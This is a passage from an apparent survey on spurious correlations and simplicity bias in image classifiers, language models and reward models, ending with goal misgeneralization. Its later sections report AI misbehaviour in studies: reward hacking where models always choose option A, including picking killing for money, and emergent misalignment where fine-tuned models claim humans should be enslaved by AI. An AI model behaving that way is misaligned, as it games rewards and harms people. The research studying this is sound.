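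Sagawa and colleagues explain the harm by memorization, as Puli and colleagues did for a perfect core feature. When the core feature is noisy, relying on it can leave more examples to memorize than relying on the spurious one. In simulated data, larger models had higher worst-group error only when the spurious correlation was strong and the core feature was noisy enough relative to the spurious one. With balanced groups, larger models did better. The same held on CelebA when the researchers discarded images until all four groups were the same size. A large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data.

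### What pretraining can and cannot correct

If a spurious feature predicts the label in the fine-tuning data, better pretraining may not help. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) separates two reasons why a model fails on new data. One is poor extrapolation, as when a model trained only on daytime photographs has to classify photographs taken at night. The other is bias in the fine-tuning data, such as the link between gender and hair color in CelebA, which can mislead a model even on combinations of the two that appear in the data.

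They derived the distinction from logistic regression. Suppose that the fine-tuning inputs vary in only some directions of the input space, and that the loss has a minimum. Gradient descent then ends at the weights

$$\hat{w} = w^{*} + w_{\text{init}}^{\perp},$$

where $w^{*}$ depends only on the fine-tuning data and $w_{\text{init}}^{\perp}$ is the part of the starting weights that lies in directions in which the data never vary. Training leaves this part unchanged. Pretraining can therefore affect the model's answers only on inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data.

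For example, suppose two features are always equal, at +1 or −1, and give the right label 98% of the time. The loss is lowest when their weights add up to 4. Training from weights of 3 and 0 adds the same amount to each and ends at 3.5 and 0.5, so the model follows the first feature if the two ever disagree. Training from zero ends at 2 and 2, so neither feature outweighs the other. But if the data include some examples in which the features disagree, and the labels of those examples are also noisy, the loss has a single minimum that training reaches from any starting weights. In this setup, pretraining affects which feature the model follows only when the two are perfectly correlated.

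Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on real networks using a measure called effective robustness. They plotted accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on ordinary ones for models trained from scratch, fitted a line, and measured how far above the line a pretrained model lay. This excludes gains that better accuracy on ordinary images would predict.

They then altered ImageNet in four ways. Two versions added nothing new to the test images. In one, a color tint predicted the label in training but not in the test, and in the other, the class frequencies changed between training and test. In the remaining two versions, the test images had unseen random tints or were upside down. Pretrained vision transformers had substantial effective robustness to the unseen tints and the flipped images, but almost none to the misleading tint or the changed frequencies. Making the biases stronger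 or weaker did not change this.

The limit also held for larger models. The largest of 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet had a billion parameters and had learned from two billion captioned images. On sketches of ImageNet objects, some of the 55 were much more robust than the line predicts. On ImageNet-V2, a new test set that closely resembles the original, none exceeded the line by more than 1.8 points. Pretraining also helped much more with sketches that could not pass for ImageNet images than with those that could.

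The clearest practical demonstration used CelebA, where a CLIP model fine-tuned on the full dataset was hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on just 64 images, made up of 32 originals and a copy of each with the hair color edited. This gave high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though all 64 images showed women. The small dataset removed the bias, and pretraining let the model apply what it had learned to images of men.

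The logistic model, however, assumes that the loss has a minimum, which is not true when a model can separate its training data, as large networks usually can. Such a network can fit the data in many ways, so its starting weights might still affect how it treats familiar kinds of images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also accept earlier evidence that pretrained language models learn more from a few counterexamples, and they count this as extrapolation. That makes the rule hard to apply to Waterbirds. A model that generalizes well from 56 waterbirds on land will rely less on the background, whether or not the improvement counts as extrapolation.

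### A watermark that means "carton"

ImageNet contains a spurious feature that affects even very large models. Many of its training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. None of the carton images in the validation set do, and a ResNet-50 recognizes only 48% of those, compared with 76% for all classes. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation image to create a test set called ImageNet-W. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points to 49.4%, and the average drop across all the models they tested was 10.7 points.

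The table shows the changes the watermark caused, in percentage points. The last column is the change in the probability a model gives to "carton", averaged over images of all classes.

| Model | Pretraining or training data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on cartons | Probability of "carton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | −8.7 | +34 | +1.20 |
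| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | −3.5 | +30 | +0.43 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14, all layers fine-tuned | 3.6 billion images | −3.1 | +18 | +0.35 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14, last layer only | 3.6 billion images | −4.9 | +8 | +0.19 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14, no fine-tuning | 400 million captioned images | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14, no fine-tuning | 2 billion captioned images | −3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |

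The overall drop in accuracy overstates how much the large models rely on the watermark, because a watermark also covers part of the picture. CLIP lost about four points but almost never misclassified other objects as cartons, so most of its loss must have another cause. Accuracy on cartons is the better measure. The watermark still raised it by 12 to 16 points for CLIP, although ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the rise amounts to only six to eight photographs. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, one of CLIP's pretraining datasets, so more data of the same kind would not necessarily remove the association.

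Model size and pretraining data seem to have had different effects. MAE, a very large transformer trained only on ImageNet, had as small an overall drop as models pretrained on billions of images. But its accuracy on cartons rose by 30 points, compared with 8 to 24 for all the models with larger pretraining sets. The SWAG results fit the account of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. Both SWAG models start from the same pretrained network, and the one with all its layers fine-tuned on ImageNet gained more than twice as much from the watermark.

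Reducing a model's reliance on one spurious feature can increase its reliance on another. For example, adding a watermark to images raised accuracy on cartons by 52 percentage points for a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, 12 more than for an ordinary ResNet-50.

### CLIP and natural backgrounds

CounterAnimal is a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animals with their original backgrounds. It separates animals in their usual surroundings from animals in unusual ones (*SwordBench*, 2026), and CLIP models classify the second group much less accurately. According to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), the accuracy gap was more than five points for every CLIP model in the original study.

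It is less clear that the backgrounds cause the whole gap. When the same paper isolated the animal from its surroundings before classifying it, the gaps for two of the strongest models, about 10 and 6 points, hardly changed. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to other differences between the two groups of photographs, such as viewpoint, the size of the animal and confusion between similar species. A natural test set avoids the artificial look of pasted birds, but its photographs differ in more than the background.

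Experiments that change only the background show that CLIP uses it. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports that adding noise to the background of loggerhead turtle photographs reduced CLIP's accuracy from 85% to 31%. A ResNet-50 lost more accuracy, falling from 97% to 23%, but an ordinary vision transformer with the same design as CLIP's lost less, falling from 77% to 46%. On Waterbirds, where the background is also the only intended difference, *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognized 88% of waterbirds on water and 70% of those on land.

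In models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, much of the reliance on spurious features seems to come from the dataset. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared the accuracy of 89 models on images with many and with few of the spurious cues typical of each class. The same classes tended to have large accuracy gaps across models, with an average correlation of 0.69. Fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's features on ImageNet removed much of its robustness on this test. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tested models on real photographs that contain a class's spurious feature but not the object. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k made models less likely to name the missing object, but they still relied heavily on the spurious feature for several classes.

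*From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were better at distinguishing true members of a class from misleading images. It also found more than 220 failures, including some types that ordinary image classifiers don't have, such as confusing the two meanings of "crane" or responding to words written in a picture. Learning from captions therefore weakened some spurious features and introduced others.

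### Texture and shape

Newer vision models seem to rely more on shape and less on texture than older ones, and this is the best-known example of a change in feature preference. In a 2019 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified these images by texture, while people mostly went by shape. Later transformers and CLIP models chose shape more often than the convolutional networks had, which suggested that scale had changed the dominant feature.

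Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the 2019 finding of texture bias. In the 2019 images, the texture filled the background as well as the object and often included pieces of shape. Participants also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them toward shape. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time in ordinary photographs. They cut images into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, did the same with a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape, and smoothed fine detail to reduce texture. The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained after each change.

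| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The loss of local shape affected the basic ResNet-50 most. The two ResNets have the same number of parameters, so the 34-point difference between them comes from training, not size. CLIP came closest to humans, but it also differs from the ResNets in architecture, size and data. The features that networks relied on also depended on the subject of the images, with networks trained on satellite images relying more on texture and those trained on medical images relying more on color.

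Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, reached a similar conclusion with a cleaner set of images, each showing only a recognizable shape or only a recognizable texture. A ResNet-50's preference for texture, where 0.5 means no preference, was 0.77 on the 2019 images and 0.49 on the new ones. Several versions of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 preferred shape on the new images, while OpenCLIP showed no consistent preference on the 2019 images. Kim and colleagues also note that this preference is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a model uses either feature. A model that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same ratio as one that recognizes 80% and 20%.

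This result is inconclusive because shuffling an image into 36 pieces may destroy more information than smoothing it does, in which case a larger loss of accuracy does not show greater reliance on the feature that was removed. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They measured how far apart the classes were relative to the spread within each class, using fixed image statistics that did not come from any of the tested networks. They then compared blurred and warped images that had lost about the same amount of this separation. All five convolutional networks did worse on the blurred images than on the warped ones, which again suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape.

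However, blurring also removes edges. Jiang and colleagues found that it reduced one of their two measures of shape to 57% of its original value, so part of the lost accuracy may come from lost shape. Whether ImageNet networks prefer texture thus depends on how one removes it and how one measures the effect. But the newer vision transformers generally kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks under both blurring and warping.

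Transformers still use texture. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, found that both convolutional networks and transformers can recognize a class from a small set of spatial frequencies, about 5% of the total. These sets mostly correspond to textures. Relying on them helped on new test images that kept the textures but hurt on drawings and other renditions, so texture is a spurious feature only for some tests.

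A preference for simple features can be useful in a pretrained model. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* measured simplicity bias in CLIP models as the ratio between their sensitivity to coarse and fine patterns. Smoothing the activation function of a CLIP ResNet-50 raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. Models with a stronger bias toward coarse patterns tended to do better on shifted images after fine-tuning, but those with a weaker bias were more robust to adversarial attacks.

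### Size and data in 194 models

The broadest recent test is *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026). It evaluated 194 public CLIP-type models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars (the benchmark with two spurious features), without fine-tuning. The table shows rank correlations between the models' scores and two measures of scale.

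| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

When only model size changed, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 lower on CelebA's worst group and 4.2 lower on UrbanCars' worst group. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with 12 increases and 13 decreases. In one SigLIP2 comparison, the score fell from 82.4% to 34.4% with the larger model, and the next size up scored 50.4%. Size was also more strongly related to accuracy on cars whose surroundings matched their type (0.52) than on cars for which both contextual cues were misleading (0.16). Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at using context, which helps only when the context matches the correct label.

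Part of the variation may come from how the models respond to text prompts rather than from context. These models compare each image with phrases such as "a photo of a jeep car", and a model that tends to match images to the phrases for one type of car will have low accuracy on some group regardless of the background. Using a different set of phrases raised the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak.

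The evidence that better training data reduces reliance on spurious features is also mixed. Models trained on a carefully filtered dataset of about two billion images averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the two sets of models also differ in architecture. Another collection has filtered and unfiltered versions of a billion images each, and models trained on either version averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, models trained on the filtered version averaged 81.1%, compared with 52.7% for those trained on the unfiltered version.

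A mid-sized SigLIP did best on both tests, scoring 86.4% on UrbanCars and 89.2% on CelebA. It had never trained on CelebA's link between gender and hair color. None of the 78 models that Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned on CelebA exceeded 51% with their original final layer. The models and procedures differ, but one would expect a gap this large if most of the bias in a fine-tuned model comes from the fine-tuning data.

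Multimodal chat models, which answer questions about images, add a language model with its own associations. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that these models may keep relying on backgrounds even when the object is missing or contradicts the scene, and that adjusting only their outputs leaves the learned association in place. The results for CLIP-type models make this plausible but do not show how strong the effect is in a chat model, which can also reason about an image before answering.

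## Which rule language models learn when the fine-tuning data fit two

Text suits the two-feature experiment better than photographs do. As with the digits joined to photographs, researchers can write training sentences for which two rules give the same label. They can then test the fine-tuned model on sentences for which the rules give opposite labels to see which rule it learned. Lovering and colleagues used this design to test if extractability predicts whether a model learns a grammatical rule or a superficial cue.

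### Learning a rule and learning to prefer it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, used the same design to ask how much text a model must read before it prefers grammar to surface patterns. They paired four linguistic features with five surface features, which gave 20 tasks:

| Linguistic features | Surface features |
|---|---|
| The main verb ends in "-ing" | The sentence contains "the" |
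| There is an irregular past-tense verb | The first word is "the" |
| There is an adjective | "The" comes before "a" |
| The subject also performs the second verb, as in "Sue is eager to sleep" (but not "Sue is likely to sleep") | The sentence is in title case |
| | The sentence is longer than a set number of words |

In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb in "-ing" and contains "the", and every negative sentence has neither. Each test sentence has only one of the two. The test sentences follow different templates from the training sentences, so a model cannot succeed by recognizing familiar phrases.

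The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic rule. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule, and 0 if it favors neither. When errors are equally common in both classes, the score equals $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of answers that follow the linguistic rule, so a share of 75% gives a score of 0.5.

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words. As a control, they first fine-tuned each model on one feature at a time. Most models learned every feature almost perfectly, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and on the "eager to sleep" construction.

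The researchers then replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with sentences that fitted only the linguistic rule. The table shows which rule the models preferred without these sentences, and how many were needed to make the models prefer the linguistic rule over the surface one.

| Words in pretraining | Preference when both rules fit all the data | Disambiguating sentences needed |
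|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | More than 100 |
| 10 million | Surface | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | Surface | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | Surface | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Often linguistic, but not always | None for some tasks |

Models could therefore learn most linguistic features long before they preferred them. This is good evidence that pretraining can change which of two features a model uses, because the pairs of features stayed the same while the pretraining changed, whereas Lovering and colleagues had compared different pairs. The comparison is imperfect because model size could vary with the amount of text, and RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web pages that were not in the other models' pretraining data.

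Whether models chose grammar depended heavily on the surface feature. Most models chose grammar over sentence length even without disambiguating sentences, but they strongly preferred title case to grammar. Title case changes nearly every word in a sentence, so it is probably far more available than length, which requires counting. RoBERTa-base usually ignored the word "the" even when that word predicted every label. Similarly, the frozen ImageNet network of Trivedi and colleagues relied mainly on photographs even when the digits were just as predictive. In both cases, pretraining led the model to favor the intended rule over a simpler one.

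### Learning from a few hundred exceptions

Warstadt and colleagues generated their sentences from templates, and many of them are odd ("The lawyer was sinking all canoes"). *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) used two large datasets written by people. The first, MultiNLI, has 393,000 pairs of sentences, and the second sentence in a pair usually follows from the first if all its words appear in the first. The other dataset has 364,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. The task was to decide whether the two questions mean the same thing, and they usually do when they are made of the same words.

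Each dataset has a matching challenge set in which shared words are misleading. MultiNLI's is HANS, whose pairs resemble the earlier example about the judge and the lawyer. Quora's is PAWS, which has pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The table shows accuracy on ordinary and challenging pairs.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
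|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random start | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large, pretrained | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base, pretrained | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large, pretrained | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining, larger models and more pretraining text all helped on HANS, where chance is 50%. None of them clearly helped on PAWS.

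Tu and colleagues found the reason in the training data. MultiNLI contains 727 pairs, less than 0.2% of the dataset, in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. To test whether these exceptions mattered, the researchers took all the pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first and removed those with the most shared words. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did no harm. Pretraining had therefore made the models better at learning from a few exceptions, but had not by itself stopped them from relying on shared words.

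The Quora data contain only 247 similar exceptions, and they are harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on HANS, accuracy quickly reached 100%, but on PAWS it rose slowly and was only about 90% with almost 12,000 training pairs. The PAWS sentences are on average more than twice as long as those in HANS and have more complicated grammar. The theory of Marty and colleagues predicts this need for more examples.

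The exceptions also took longer to learn. BERT-base stopped improving on ordinary MultiNLI pairs after about three passes through the data but kept improving on HANS until about the tenth. Its training loss on the exceptions took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Stopping training when accuracy on ordinary pairs levels off therefore produces a model that relies more on shared words than it would after more training.

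More recent work has tried to make use of this delay. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, analyzed a simplified transformer that learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. A feature's strength, $\lambda$, is how much the data vary along it. Early in learning, the weight $v$ on the feature that the model is currently learning grows according to

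$$\tau\,\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2 ,$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of training. From a small starting value $v_0$, growth takes a time of roughly $\tau/(\lambda^2 v_0)$, so a feature half as strong takes about four times as long.

The method trains a small language model briefly, records its loss on each example, and then gives extra weight to the examples whose loss stayed high when fine-tuning other models. It resembles Just Train Twice. It raised accuracy on mathematical problems by up to a relative 18% for models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters. But the problems contained no known spurious feature, so this result doesn't establish that the method would stop a model from using a shortcut. The gain may simply come from more practice on difficult problems.

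### Preferences that appear without fine-tuning

The examples in a prompt can also fit two rules. In in-context learning, a user puts labeled examples in the prompt and the model labels a new one without any change to its weights, so any preference between the rules must come from earlier training. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave prompts with 16 examples to two versions of GPT-3. The first, davinci, had only general pretraining. The second, text-davinci-002, had also learned to follow instructions.

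When the examples were positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, both models labeled new reviews by sentiment rather than subject. They also used sentiment rather than length, punctuation or the presence of words such as "food". For toxic comments, neither model showed a clear tendency to use toxicity or the alternatives.

The two models differed on MultiNLI, where the intended rule was whether one sentence follows from the other. The table shows how often each model followed another feature instead of the intended rule when the two gave different labels.

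| Alternative feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Government text or telephone conversation | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Shared words | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Sentence length | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation words | 41.9% | 34.7% |

Davinci most favored the type of text, a more substantial feature than title case. Distinguishing fiction from a government report helps a model predict the next word, so pretraining gives it a lot of practice at this. It gets less direct practice at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pretraining thus favored a familiar feature over the intended one. The model trained on instructions had the opposite preference, perhaps because that training included similar tasks, though the two models also differed in their pretraining data.

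Si and colleagues then tried to change these preferences. Naming the labels after the types of text raised text-davinci-002's use of text type from 28.7% to 95.5%. Shared words were much harder to promote, and the model followed the shared-words rule only 51.9% of the time even when half of the examples fitted only that rule. Averaged over all the alternative features, adding a sentence of explanation to each example worked better than adding examples that ruled out the original preference. A few examples that break a correlation seem to have less effect in a prompt than in fine-tuning, where the model can train on them many times.

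A model that favors sentiment when prompted may also not do so after fine-tuning. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on about 4,000 restaurant reviews, in which all the positive reviews mentioned ambiance and none of the negative ones did. The model learned to predict a positive review whenever the word appeared. The models and prompts differ too much for a direct comparison with GPT-3, but Trivedi and colleagues saw a similar change in one image network, which relied far more on digits when all of its layers were trainable.

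### Reward models and familiar personas

Few real fine-tuning datasets fit exactly two clear rules. For example, a reward model learns to score responses, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot. In the reward model's training data, the response that follows the instruction better is usually also more truthful, more polite and more like ordinary writing, so any of these features could explain the labels.

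Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-30B to choose the better of two responses. They tested it on 69 changes between training and test data. When only the subject or difficulty changed, the model often performed well. For instance, after training on Python programming, it was 84% accurate on questions about American history.

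Other tests separated instruction-following from features that usually accompany it. One instruction asked for the name of an animal that barks, written without capital letters, but mentioned a $100 reward for using them. Reward models often preferred the response with capital letters. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and answers that repeated common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to recognize personas typical of internet text, such as a helpful person or one who wants a reward, instead of checking whether a response followed the instruction.

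The reward model chose the response with lower perplexity (the one the pretrained model predicts better) on 70% of test pairs, but chose the response that followed the instruction on only 66%. It was capable of doing better, because fine-tuning on the test tasks themselves gave nearly perfect accuracy on most of them.

The agreement is surprising because the reward model's final layer started with random weights, so swapping the labels for good and bad responses would have trained it to prefer the opposite. Low perplexity may itself have been a spurious feature, which could explain the agreement, since it identified the better response in 67% to 78% of the training pairs. If so, reward models should have followed it more closely when it was more accurate in training, but the correlation was only about 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that during fine-tuning the model more readily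 learns features that were common in the pretraining text, though they describe their evidence as weak. Their suggestion fits the results for davinci, and for CLIP, which keeps some associations between animals and backgrounds from its captioned photographs.

Changing the model less helped a little. One method left the weights unchanged and scored responses along a single direction in the model's internal representation, which it found by comparing good and bad training responses. On the 15 hardest tests, this closed about a quarter of the gap between the low-perplexity rule's accuracy and the best achievable accuracy, while ordinary fine-tuning closed a twelfth. But the method's accuracy was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15. Like last-layer retraining on unbalanced data, it had no information about which of several correlated features was the intended one.

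Among models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, larger ones did better when only the subject or difficulty changed. They did no better on average when the test separated instruction-following from the features that usually accompany it, and their mistakes more often matched those of the low-perplexity rule. Similarly, in Sarridis and colleagues' results on UrbanCars, larger models gained more on cars with typical surroundings than on cars with misleading ones.

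### When the right answer is always A

Fine-tuning now often uses reinforcement learning that rewards each correct answer. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained ten models this way on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems. The correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They trained a control group of models on the same problems with the options shuffled.

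On 135 new problems with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 67% accurate after ordinary training. After training on problems whose answer was always A, it chose A 99% of the time and its accuracy was 26%, about the same as guessing. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. Both models mostly followed the trivial rule of choosing A, despite having gained considerable mathematical ability in pretraining.

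The larger Qwen2.5 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, remained accurate and rarely used the shortcut of answering "A". Size alone cannot explain this, since Llama 3.1-8B failed almost completely despite being larger than one of the Qwen models that showed little sign of the problem. The order of training may partly explain why models learned the shortcut. In the first stage, they gave only a letter with no working, which makes arithmetic problems much harder to solve and leaves "A" as the easiest way to earn a reward.

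Some models still solved the problems but did not use the result. In one case, the biased Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one drink cost $2 more than another, then chose option A, which was 3. A language model judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of the biased model's responses, compared with 6% after ordinary training. A stricter check, based only on the final number in the reasoning, gave 19% and 0%. The true rate is uncertain, but both checks showed a large increase.

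This resembles the Waterbirds networks that still represented the bird but classified images by the background. However, written reasoning is not the same as an internal representation. The reward also did not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so training put little pressure on the models to change it, and the experiment does not test whether stronger pressure would have damaged it.

The habit of choosing A spread beyond mathematics. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. Asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, it picked killing in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B, so its answer depended on the option's position rather than its content. Further training with shuffled options corrected some models but not others, and Qwen2.5-1.5B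 still chose the harmful option A 70% of the time. Most of the larger Qwen and Llama models almost never chose it.

A careful developer would notice if the answer were always at A, but subtler correlations occur by accident. Tülu 3, an open family of chat models, has public fine-tuning data, so researchers can trace its behavior to the data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that Tülu 3 had learned to write "I hope it is correct". In the training data, this phrase went with mathematics problems that had several parts and featured a character. Tülu 3 also wrote it in response to coding questions with the same two features, while Meta's own chat version of the underlying Llama model never used the phrase.

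*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. All three learned accidental patterns, such as keeping replies short in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model followed these patterns most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. Although mostly harmless, the patterns show that a large pretrained model can learn a link between unrelated features from ordinary data, even when pretraining gave no basis for it.

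### Narrow and broad lessons from the same data

The two rules that fit a dataset can also differ in scope. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. The training examples fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code when asked for code, and a broader one, to behave harmfully in general. The resulting models sometimes followed the broader rule, for example by claiming that humans should be enslaved by AI. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

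How often models trained on insecure code become broadly misaligned depends heavily on the model and the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions selected for interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using a new set of 240 prompts. To exclude the general effects of fine-tuning, they compared each model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, did so in both training runs. Three more did so in one of the two runs.

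Larger models were more likely to learn the broad rule, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the strength of the effect. The correlation came mostly from models with more than 200 billion parameters. More capable models may have a clearer representation of harmful behavior in general, which would make the broad rule easier to learn. Schreiber and Goldstein did not test this.

Models usually learned the narrow rule first. In the seven runs that led to broad misalignment, models had learned on average 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. In five of these runs, stopping at that checkpoint avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. For GPT-4o, a learning rate of 3% of the default removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and reduced task performance only slightly. With the digits and photographs, by contrast,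 more training on the same data could not make networks learn a second rule. The learning-rate result is the reverse of Barsbey and colleagues' finding that higher learning rates reduced reliance on spurious features.

Early stopping worked much less well with other data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent this in any model while keeping 90% of its task performance. This result overstates how far the misalignment generalized, because it was measured with questions about human safety, which are already close to reckless medical advice. On a test of truthfulness, which is further from the training task, only 7 of the 12 models declined.

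Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also failed to separate the two rules. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run fitted the training data at least as well as another and also behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. Financial advice, like medical advice, is close to what people ask chatbots for, so the narrow rule may be harder to learn on its own from such data than from code.

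Fine-tuning generally seems to affect a model's answers more when prompts are closer to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 test prompts were from the average training prompt in a model's internal representation before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 without fine-tuning. Narrow and broad generalization are therefore the ends of a scale, and a model's pretrained representation helps determine how broadly it generalizes from the fine-tuning data.

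That representation reflects form as well as meaning. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code without changing its content, and models trained on the code gave fewer misaligned answers to general questions. The change of format lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average across all the models and datasets in this test. If the models had learned only to be harmful, the format should have mattered much less.

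Response length, a surface feature, also misled researchers who tried to reverse the misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of well-behaved examples at first seemed to remove it almost at once, mostly because the responses differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, further fine-tuning could make the models misaligned and then aligned again, repeatedly.

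## What the evidence means for arguments about goal misgeneralization

In the experiments so far, a network that relied on the wrong feature usually gave a wrong label. A trained system that acts in an environment can fail similarly through goal misgeneralization, in which it stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Both goals lead to good results in training and to different behavior only afterwards, much as a bird and its background suggest different labels when a duck stands on a lawn. In several arguments about the risks of advanced AI, simplicity bias is the reason to expect goal misgeneralization to happen often.

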